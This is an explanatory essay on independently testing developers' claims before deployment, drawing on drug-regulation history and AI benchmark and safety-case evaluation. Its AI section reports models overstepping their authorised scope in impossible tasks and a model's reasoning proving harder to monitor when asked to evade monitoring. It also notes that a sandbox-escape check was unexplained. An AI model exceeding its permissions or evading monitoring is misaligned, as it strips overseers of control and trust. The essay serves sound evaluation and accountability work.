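# Testing Developers' Efficacy and Safety Claims Before Deployment

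## What an unverified claim is and who has to prove it

Developers of medicines, machines and software make claims about what their products do (efficacy) and what harm they will not do (safety). A claim is unverified until someone other than the developer has found out whether it is true. Before then, someone usually has to decide whether to approve, buy or use the product.

Suppose a hospital is considering software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The vendor says it detects eight in ten cases hours before doctors would. The hospital's purchasing committee has a slide deck, a price and perhaps a paper written by the vendor's employees. If the claim is true and the committee declines, some patients will die whom the software would have saved. But if the committee buys software that doesn't work as claimed, nurses will chase false alarms and may miss a sick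 patient because the software raised no alert. The committee cannot tell from the vendor's figure alone whether the claim is true.

Eight in ten is probably a figure for efficacy, which means performance under test conditions: tidy records, patients whom the vendor selected, no busy ward. The hospital needs to know about effectiveness, which is performance in ordinary use, where laboratory results arrive late and staff mute the alarms. (US drug law makes no distinction between the two words, so older medical sources often swap them.)

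Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether a claim is true. An evaluation is any test that measures how a product performs, whoever runs it, so a developer can publish many evaluations of its own product without anyone having verified its claims. An audit examines the developer as well as the product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term for work in which outsiders with deep access to an AI company's unpublished information verify its safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

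People also use "repeated" to describe three different checks on a result. In a re-analysis, a second team redoes the calculation using the vendor's own patient records. This can catch arithmetic errors or exclusions that favor the vendor, but not faults in the records themselves. In a replication, the team runs the same test on new patients of the same kind, which can expose a lucky sample. External validation moves the test to a new population or setting, such as a rural hospital with older patients and different equipment. A program can pass the first two checks and still fail external validation, which is the best guide of the three to how the program will perform on the buying hospital's own wards.

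### What the developer knows and the decider does not

The vendor knows how many versions of the program it built, which patients it tested each one on, and which results it left out of the slide deck. The committee knows none of this unless it asks, and it may not know what to ask. The vendor also earns money if the committee interprets the reported number generously.

Doctors were in the committee's position for decades. Waxman's *A History of Adverse Drug Experiences* (2003) collects what witnesses told the US Congress in the 1950s and early 1960s. They said that hundreds of new drugs came out each year, that the advertising misled in subtle ways, and that manufacturers rarely ran adequate tests of whether a drug worked. The evidence that existed was unpublished or scattered through hundreds of journals, and most physicians had neither the time nor the training to study detailed clinical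 reports. Waxman was not neutral, since he was a congressman arguing against loosening the drug laws, but he cites the testimony for each point. Brundage and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI, that outsiders can rarely tell from public information exactly how an evaluation was conducted, whether its result applies in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

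Honest developers overestimate their products too, and one way they do so is by reporting the same score they used to choose the product. Suppose the vendor builds twenty versions of its program, each of which truly catches 80 percent of sepsis cases, and tests each version on a separate sample of 400 sepsis patients. Chance alone will scatter the twenty scores around 80 percent with a standard error of 2 percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 400). The best of twenty such scores lies, on average, about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate. If the vendor ships the version with the best score and reports that score, it will therefore announce, on average, nearly 84 percent for a program that catches 80. A fresh test of that version would, on average, bring the figure back down to 80.

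Sincere belief does not prevent this sort of error. Most physicians were not selling the drugs they judged, but a concern throughout the congressional hearings on drugs was that their impressions of what works are "treacherous", however fervently held. Justice William O. Douglas described this concern in a 1973 Supreme Court opinion (reproduced by FindLaw).

### How medicine moved the burden of proof

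Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, as amended in 1912, the US government could act against a false claim of cure only if it proved that the seller intended fraud. Waxman gives the example of Banbar, which its maker promoted for diabetes. Banbar did not work, and many diabetics took it instead of insulin, the only effective treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracked down many of these patients and learned that a large number had died. It took the maker to court and lost because it could not prove deliberate fraud.

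The law did not require any test of safety either. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and found it satisfactory. The company then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Diethylene glycol, normally used as an antifreeze, is a deadly poison. A few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger, as would a search of the medical journals, several of which had already reported its toxicity.

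The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Massengill had made and distributed 240 gallons, and inspectors, local officials and doctors recovered all but about six, which caused all of the deaths. FDA could seize the stock only for misbranding, on the ground that the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the mixture contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency would have had no legal authority to recover it. The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, denied any responsibility and said that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product". He was right in the narrow sense that the factory had mixed what the chemist specified, but nobody had tested whether a person could safely drink it.

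Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. A manufacturer now had to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, but this shifted only part of the burden of proof to the manufacturer. As the National Academies explain, a company could start selling 60 days after it submitted its evidence unless FDA found the drug unsafe, so a drug could go on sale simply because an overworked or timid regulator had not acted. The Act did not require proof that a drug worked. FDA no longer had to prove fraud to challenge a false claim, but it did have to prove in court that the claim was false, and the product stayed on sale in the meantime. Waxman cites figures from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, showing that cases of this type that ended between 1955 and 1957 had taken from several months to nine years.

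The 1938 law was still in force when thalidomide reached the United States. The American firm Richardson-Merrell had licensed the sedative from its German maker, Chemie Grünenthal, and applied to FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). West Germans were then taking a million doses a day. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts that the company regarded American approval as a formality. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, was given the application and noticed that it offered anecdotal testimony instead of clinical data. A Merrell executive pressed her with phone calls, letters and visits, and the company kept sending what it believed was proof, but she would not approve the drug. About a year later, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*,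 researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to clusters of severe limb defects, which turned out to involve thousands of babies.

Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because Merrell had not shown that it was safe. She had not discovered that it deformed babies. If regulators must find evidence of harm before they can refuse a drug, that evidence will often come from patients who have already been harmed.

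The near miss helped pass a pending bill, the Drug Amendments of 1962 (the Kefauver–Harris Amendments). From then on, a new drug could not go on sale until FDA approved it, and the agency had 180 days to decide. The manufacturer had to show not only that the drug was safe but also that it worked, by "substantial evidence", which Congress defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. FDA's later regulations required these investigations to have a written plan, a sound method for choosing subjects, steps to limit bias, and a comparison with a control. Isolated case reports and "random experience" did not count.

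Critics think this was the wrong lesson. In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the amendments would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster, and that they have caused more deaths than it did because companies have since developed fewer useful drugs. They are right about the first point. Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the 1938 safety rule, and nobody disputed that it worked as a sedative. Their larger claim is much harder to check, since it depends on an estimate of drugs that nobody developed. Whether proof of efficacy was worth demanding depends on how often sellers' claims of benefit held up when somebody checked them, which is easier to establish. The evidence on this is unusually good because the 1962 law also required FDA to review the drugs it had let through on safety alone.

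### The Drug Efficacy Study

FDA gave the first stage of this job to the National Academy of Sciences and its research council, which began the Drug Efficacy Study in April 1966. According to the archive description in the Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*, thirty panels with a total of 180 specialists judged each claim for a drug separately. They used the manufacturers' briefs, further evidence they requested from the manufacturers, FDA's files and the medical literature. FDA had invited the companies to send their best data, so the panels were reviewing the companies' strongest case.

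According to Douglas's opinion, the panels evaluated about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs and found that 70 percent of the claims lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 drugs, about one in nine, effective for every use their makers claimed. Waxman says over 80 percent of uses lacked adequate evidence. The panels graded claims on a scale that included "probably effective" and "possibly effective", and Douglas and Waxman may have counted different grades as lacking evidence.

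The results look better when counted by product instead of by claim. By 1984, FDA had found about 2,225 of some 3,400 products effective for at least one use, according to its 2016 reply to Congress, reprinted in Karst (2016), *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. Waxman reports that 1,099 of 3,443 drugs, about a third, could not be shown to work for any use, including some that had been among the 200 best sellers. Taken together, the counts of claims and products show that most often a drug had some useful effect but also carried claims its maker could not support. A buyer who asks only whether a drug works will miss those unsupported claims.

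Some of the claims that failed for lack of substantial evidence may well have been true. Before 1962, no law had required the companies to run controlled trials of efficacy. It would also be a mistake to assume that the 70 percent figure applies to AI products. But the study does show how little evidence there can be behind confident claims when nobody has to produce any.

One example is Lutrexin, which Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold for premature labour and threatened miscarriage, among other uses. FDA told the firm from the start that its studies were not well enough controlled to justify the claims, but had to allow its sale because the 1938 law let the agency consider only safety. When the panel later asked for proof of efficacy, Hynson sent a list of literature references, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel was not persuaded, and FDA withdrew its approval.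 The Supreme Court upheld the agency's power to withdraw approval without a hearing when a company had no adequate evidence, but a majority thought Hynson had submitted enough to deserve a hearing.

Checking products already on sale has also taken decades. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a May 2026 final decision on certain combined hormone tablets, sixty years after the panels started work. FDA has yet to close five proceedings, and the drugs they cover may stay on the market until it does.

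### Who decides about AI

Whatever duties recent AI statutes impose, AI models are usually released more the way drugs were before 1962 than after. A company trains a model, and its own staff run most of the tests, though independent evaluators (outside organisations that do not answer to the company for their findings) sometimes run some of them. The company writes up the results in a document called a system card, and its executives or release committee then decide whether to release the model. This is as if Merrell had reviewed its own thalidomide application, with Kelsey at the FDA informed but not asked to approve it.

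Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework", and they argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and stand to gain from demand for audits, so their support for audits deserves somewhat less weight, but their description of the current arrangement is harder to dispute.

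The comparison with drugs has limits. Many AI developers spend heavily on safety, according to the same paper, and the test results in a system card cover far more than Massengill's check for flavour. A drug also has a fixed composition and a short list of uses, whereas a general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses and its developer keeps changing it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A 180-day review like the FDA's might end after the company had already replaced the model.

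The people who have to act on these claims differ in what they can see and what they can refuse. A regulator can block a sale or demand records, but only where a statute lets it. A buyer, such as the hospital with its sepsis program, can decline to sign or make the contract depend on a trial with its own patients. Schools, law firms, hospitals and other institutions whose staff use the product often consider the claims only after employees have opened their own accounts, and can then only restrict the use. The developer's board and release committee can ask for every failed test before the model is released, and nobody else can count on getting those results. But their members work for the company or own shares in it, and the company earns nothing from the model until they approve its release.

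## Restating the claim so that it can be tested

Nobody can test the claim "detects eight in ten cases hours before doctors would" as written, because it leaves out which patients the vendor counted, what they treated as a case, and how they knew when the doctors would have acted. Before the hospital committee asks for more evidence, it should rewrite the claim under the headings below. The answers in the right-hand column are invented, but real ones need to be about this specific.

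| Item | Question | An answer that someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | Which release, with which alert setting? | Release 3.2, alerting at a risk score of 6 or more |
| Population or task | Whose records? | Adults on general wards, not intensive care |
| Comparator | Earlier than what? | The doctor's first order for antibiotics |
| Endpoint | What counts as success? | An alert at least two hours before that order, in patients who meet a named definition of sepsis |
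| Conditions | Live, or from completed records? | Live, with laboratory results arriving as late as they usually do |
| Threshold | What result would be too poor to buy? | Under 70 percent of cases, or more than five false alarms for each true one |
| Uncertainty | How far off could the figure be? | 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 76 to 84 |

The committee should set the threshold itself, before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept 68 percent as close enough to 70.

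The comparator also needs a careful definition. Hospitals don't record the moment a doctor first suspects sepsis, so the vendor must have used a recorded event in its place, such as the antibiotic order. But the doctor may have ordered blood tests well before that because they already suspected sepsis. If the program uses those test orders as data, it is partly detecting the doctor's own suspicion.

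The endpoint (the outcome that decides whether a test succeeded) must include false alarms, which the vendor's sentence doesn't mention, because a program that raised an alert for every patient would catch every case. Suppose 5 in 100 ward patients develop sepsis, and the program alerts for 80 percent of them and for 20 percent of everyone else. For every 100 patients, nurses would get 4 correct alerts and 19 false ones.

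### Following the claim back to its evidence

Once the committee has written out the claim, it has to trace the number back through each citation to the original count, then fill in the same headings for that count. The answers for the claim and the count often don't match.

In the 1990s and 2000s, doctors heard repeatedly that patients who took opioids for pain rarely became addicted. Many of the articles that said so cited *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics* (Porter and Jick, 1980), a five-sentence letter to the New England Journal of Medicine.

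Jane Porter and Hershel Jick had examined files from a Boston programme that monitored hospital patients. Of 39,946 patients, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Porter and Jick found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, and considered only one of them major. That is roughly one in 3,000, but the 11,882 would have included anyone who had a single dose, and WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* describes the hospital stays as brief. Porter and Jick gave no doses or lengths of treatment, and did not mention any follow-up after discharge. Their count is relevant to whether medical patients often become addicted during a hospital stay, but has almost no bearing on someone who takes opioids every day for years because of a bad back.

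Decades later, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 articles that had cited the letter. Of these, 439 (72 percent) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81 percent) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. Other letters the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations. According to CBS News, one author who cited the letter wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

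Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis in North America. Although a citation count can't measure how many prescriptions the letter influenced, it does show that hundreds of authors, who could have checked the letter in about a minute, repeated its conclusion without the fact about the patients that their readers most needed.

Citations rose after Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone. Purdue also claimed, in a video for doctors to show patients, that opioids cause addiction in less than 1 percent of patients. FDA considered this claim unsubstantiated. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 2003 that Purdue had given its sales force 14,000 copies of the video. Meanwhile, the patients became less and less like Porter and Jick's, as annual OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from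 about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002.

A careful doctor might have checked the drug's label instead, since the FDA had approved it. The December 1995 label, reproduced as a court exhibit in *Declaration of Christopher J. Stanley* (Stanley, 2019), described addiction from legitimate pain treatment as "very rare". It also included the claim that delayed absorption, which the tablets provided, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug".

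The label did not identify who believed this, or on what evidence. In testimony that Purdue quoted in a statement published by Marketplace (2017), a witness, Dr. Reder, agreed that the company had given FDA no studies showing that the tablets reduced abuse. He thought somebody at FDA had added the phrase, and he defended it as a general statement based on the "rate hypothesis", the idea that people are less likely to abuse a drug that acts slowly.

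That idea might have been right for people who swallowed the tablets whole. But the same label warned that breaking, chewing or crushing them could release a potentially toxic dose at once. The claim was about people who abuse drugs, and they have no reason to follow the dosing instructions, so it depended on a condition they were likely to break. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* treats the sentence as an error by FDA. For a buyer, a regulator's approval of a document is not evidence for every sentence in it.

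### When an easier measure stands in for the outcome

Even if the evidence is real and comes from the right patients, the test may have measured the wrong outcome. Deaths and strokes take years to count, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome that stands in for the one that matters.

Heart attack survivors who develop frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. This suggested that they would save lives, but nobody knew whether they did.

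The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in June 1987. Patients had six or more extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. Each first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine while a portable monitor recorded whether the extra beats became less frequent. By March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this stage and 1,727 (75 percent) had responded, according to *Preliminary report (1989)*. Only the responders went on to the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they received.

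This test was about as favourable to the drugs as possible, because every patient had already shown the improvement that was supposed to protect them. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs also increased the events they were meant to prevent, with 33 arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests in the preliminary count, against 9 on placebo.

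The moricizine trial continued until August 1991, when the investigators stopped it early because it also had excess deaths, according to Veeva's copy of the registry record.

A treatment's total effect on deaths is its effect through the surrogate plus its effect by every other route. The heart monitor could register only the first part, so doctors watching it saw only success. But the harm the drugs did in some other way outweighed any good they did by suppressing extra beats.

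A surrogate is trustworthy if the treatment has little effect on the real outcome by other routes. Past trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome can help show whether this is so. In those trials, the treatments that improved the surrogate most should also have improved the outcome most. A higher death rate among patients with worse readings isn't enough evidence, because a damaged heart might cause both the extra beats and the deaths. Blood pressure has a good record as a surrogate for stroke, across drugs that lower it in different ways. Even so, a drug with a new mechanism could do harm by a route that researchers had no reason to examine in earlier trials.

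AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score their models, are also surrogates. A company that buys a coding model wants its programmers to finish more working software, and a benchmark score is useful to the company only as far as it predicts that. Few buyers have evidence comparable to the blood-pressure trials. They would need a record of several models showing that those with higher scores also produced better results at work.

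A model's score can also rise without its work improving, for instance if it saw the test problems during training. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for its new flagship model, includes a check for this. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because earlier exposure to old flaws might have inflated that result, OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws found in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39 percent. The drop doesn't prove that Astra remembered the old flaws, since recent ones may be harder to exploit. But the 39 percent is the more relevant score for anyone worried about attacks on new software.

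ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, uses the games to study how far AI still is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are therefore a surrogate for a much broader ability. The score compares the player's actions with a human baseline, so it is not the share of games solved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

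If the ARC-AGI-3 score tracked general ability closely, other measures should rise with it. Some did. In OpenAI's launch table, the score on a set of scientific computing tasks rose from 22.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to 64.6 percent for Astra. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compiled by an outside firm, Sol scored 60.9 and Astra 61.2. Artificial Analysis released a harder version the next day, and the index is itself only a surrogate for general ability. Still, nobody could have inferred from the index alone how much the ARC-AGI-3 score had risen.

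### One model, two scores, one day

The size of the increase depends on the test conditions. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same private set of games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The main difference was the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts during a test.

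ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry written notes from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had its notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. The Provider Adapter harness instead keeps the private reasoning and summarises long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

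The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published the full set, from which these rows come:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at maximum and 45 at high. Astra did far better on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than it did on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

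OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the benchmark. It had argued for its preferred settings in July, when turning them on raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them in products that preserve it, so a test that discards that reasoning measures a setup most of its customers will never use. This is a reasonable argument for reporting the higher score.

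OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent and mentioned Astra's harness only in a footnote. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, still a roughly eightfold improvement. The Next Web admits that it repeated the mismatched pair in its own launch coverage. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went well beyond the benchmark, suggesting that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model.

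According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with its own maker's memory features. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It calls Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and do not capture the complexity of the real world.

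The 62.7 percent score supports the claim that Astra is much better than Sol at these games when both have the same minimal help. The 99.9 percent score supports the claim that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, plays nearly all of them as efficiently as the human baseline. A company that will use those features should give more weight to the higher score, while one whose own software discards the model's reasoning should expect something closer to the lower. The higher score doesn't show that only Astra can do this. The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level.

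### Turning "the model is safe" into claims that can fail

A score has an endpoint, even if people misread it, but the claim "the model is safe" has none because it doesn't specify which harms, to whom, or how often. The usual remedy is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular system in a particular setting, lists the ways the system could cause serious harm, and makes a sub-claim for each. A sub-claim might be that the model can't cause the harm, that it can but doesn't try, or that safeguards would stop it. Each sub-claim needs its own evidence and a statement of its assumptions. The safety case also has to include an argument that the list is complete and that the sub-claims together are enough to support the top claim.

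One example is the claim that Astra, as OpenAI sells it, will not cause serious damage to other people's computers. Astra could cause such damage by helping an attacker. OpenAI can't argue that Astra is unable to help, since expert testers found that without production safeguards it could use previously unknown flaws to break into hardened browsers. The sub-claim therefore has to be about the safeguards, for instance that a skilled attacker could not get a working attack out of the released version in two weeks. Evidence for this would come from people who had spent two weeks trying, not from ExploitBench scores.

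Astra could also do damage without any attacker, by going beyond what its user had authorised. OpenAI has some direct evidence about this risk from a test of how models behave when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol went outside its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. A second sub-claim might be that monitoring would catch Astra if it did overstep. OpenAI's evidence for this is weaker, because it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

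A sub-claim that ordinary mistakes will cause no harm at all would already be false. On computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour, Astra's failure rate was 2.4 percent, compared with 22 percent for Sol. Whether 2.4 percent is acceptable depends on what the failures were and how often real users would set such tasks.

When the claim is split up like this, a critic can challenge one part at a time, and the developer can see which part to repair. Splitting it up doesn't protect anyone from a harm that nobody listed. Massengill, for example, didn't check whether its elixir was poisonous.

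Sub-claims also tend to rest on statements like "we found no evidence of harm", which readers easily mistake for "we found evidence of no harm". For example, ARC Prize ran a separate test in which Astra could write and run programs inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and reported in a footnote that "No evidence of trying to break out of the sandbox was observed." This is useful to know, but the test was meant to show how Astra played games with extra tools, and ARC Prize does not explain in the footnote how anyone looked for an escape.

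A clean result should be more reassuring when the test was more likely to find the problem if it existed. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would catch the tendency 10 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the regulator's estimate from 20 percent to about 18 percent. If it would catch the tendency 95 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 1 percent. A developer could truthfully report finding no evidence of harm after a clean result on either test.

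By this standard OpenAI's test of authorised scope is better than most, because Sol's 48 percent shows that the test can bring out the behaviour. A reader would still want the number of attempts, since a model that never oversteps in 100 attempts could have a true rate as high as 3 percent. Astra may also behave differently on tasks that don't resemble the test.

OpenAI tells readers of its launch post that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". No test result could prove that sentence wrong. A version that a test could prove wrong might read:

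> This claim covers the release of GPT-6 Astra available to business customers on a stated date, running in Codex with Auto-review on. When given coding tasks that are impossible within its permissions, Astra will go outside the systems it is permitted to use in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, and less often than GPT-5.6 Sol under the same settings. Reviewers who do not know which model they are judging will decide each case from the activity logs. The claim fails unless the whole 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's rate lies below 1 in 100.

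Codex is OpenAI's coding product, and Auto-review is its built-in check on what the model is about to do. The limit of 1 in 100 is an example, and a bank would presumably want a stricter one. The restated claim also covers far less than the original. A customer who planned to leave Astra working unattended would need similar claims about other risks, such as deleted files and leaked data.

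## Obtaining all the results, including the unfavourable ones

Once the claim is precise enough to test, the buyer should find out which tests the developer has already run and the result of each. Suppose the sepsis vendor tried its program at eight hospitals and it worked at four. If the slide deck covers only those four, the committee could find no errors in its numbers and still badly overestimate how well the program works.

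Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and leaving out the others. The simplest way is to leave a failed study unpublished, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals fill with the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by chance.

A company can also publish the study but switch the endpoint. The sepsis vendor might have planned to count deaths, found no difference, and reported length of stay instead. If researchers test a useless program on eight unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. With twenty outcomes it is 64 percent. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers these figures. A reader who sees only the successful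 outcome doesn't know how many others were tested.

Harms can go unreported if the company stops counting them too early. A vendor might spend twelve weeks counting the cases its program caught but only eight counting the cases it missed. Harms can also be recorded under a milder heading. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among patients on antidepressants that went unreported because they were coded as emotional lability, hospital admissions or drop-outs. The same article criticises published analyses that leave out patients who quit a trial, since some quit because the drug made them ill or did nothing.

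Finally, a company can test many versions of a product and report only the best score, like the sepsis vendor with its twenty versions. This is much easier for AI developers than for drug companies, because making another variant of a model costs far less than developing another drug.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Outsiders can usually only guess at unpublished results. Antidepressants are an exception, because a company seeking FDA approval must give the agency the plans for its later-stage trials before they begin, and then the results of all of them. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the journals for each one.

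| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published report would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94 percent) apparently positive. The FDA's files showed that 38 of 74 trials (51 percent) were positive.

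Turner and his colleagues then calculated the drugs' effect size, which is the difference in average improvement between drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA data, so selective publication had inflated it by 32 percent. The drugs still beat placebo when all the trials were counted, but by less than doctors would have concluded from the journals.

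The inflation ranged from 11 percent for one drug to 69 percent for another, so a doctor could not have corrected for it by taking the same fraction off every published result. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which used the same data, the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from none for fluoxetine to 60 percent for sertraline and 67 percent for bupropion. A doctor using the journals to choose between fluoxetine and bupropion therefore had results from all of the fluoxetine trials but only a third of the bupropion trials.

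The study couldn't determine who was responsible. Companies may not have submitted the failed trials, or journals may have rejected them, or both.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 30 trials, the FDA judged 15 positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47 percent) were published with their true result, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. The inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and nearly disappeared when the researchers included fewer of the doses.

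That is a real improvement, but eight failed trials still didn't reach readers as failures. Five were unpublished trials of one drug, vilazodone. Two trials of desvenlafaxine each failed, but then appeared together in one paper that reported a positive result. Turner and colleagues found that pooling the two trials would not alone have produced a significant result. The paper had also changed how it handled patients who dropped out, and it didn't report the separate, unsuccessful results until the fifth page of its results section.

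### How missing results came to light

SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, ran Study 329 to test whether paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, helped depressed teenagers. The 275 participants took paroxetine, an older antidepressant, or a placebo. The 2001 journal article on the study presented paroxetine as effective and safe. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts that a medical communications company ghostwrote the article, with limited input from the named authors, and that SmithKline Beecham distributed it to doctors who prescribed the drug to teenagers.

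The trial had failed. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, who studied company documents released in a lawsuit, reported in 2008 that paroxetine did no better than placebo on either of the two primary outcomes in the original plan, or on any of the six secondary ones. The company had tested at least 19 more outcomes, and paroxetine did better than placebo on four of them.

New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its trials in children. The settlement required the company to post its trial results online. This later allowed Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) to study a complete set of the company's trials in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*. Study 329 also featured in the government's case that led to the company's 2012 settlement.

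The full re-analysis did not appear until 2015, when Le Noury and colleagues published it in the BMJ. Following the original plan, they found that patients improved by 10.7 points on the depression scale with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also looked at the case report forms, on which doctors record what happens to each patient. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data*, they reclassified as suicidality some events that the company had filed under headings such as "mood lability". They had these forms for only 34 percent of the patients, so they may have missed other such events.

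The re-analysts used judgement when they recoded these events, as the company had, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether they were biased in the opposite direction. But the efficacy result doesn't depend on the recoding. The article has also remained influential in some ways since its correction, and researchers still have to deal with trials like it. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, set out to measure how much older trials with serious data problems have influenced estimates of which drugs help teenagers.

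The published article on Merck's VIGOR trial of the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) reported most of the unfavourable results but left out three heart attacks. The trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and the article appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen. The article also gave heart attack rates of 0.4 percent on Vioxx (17 patients) and 0.1 percent on naproxen (4 patients), and suggested that naproxen had protected the heart.

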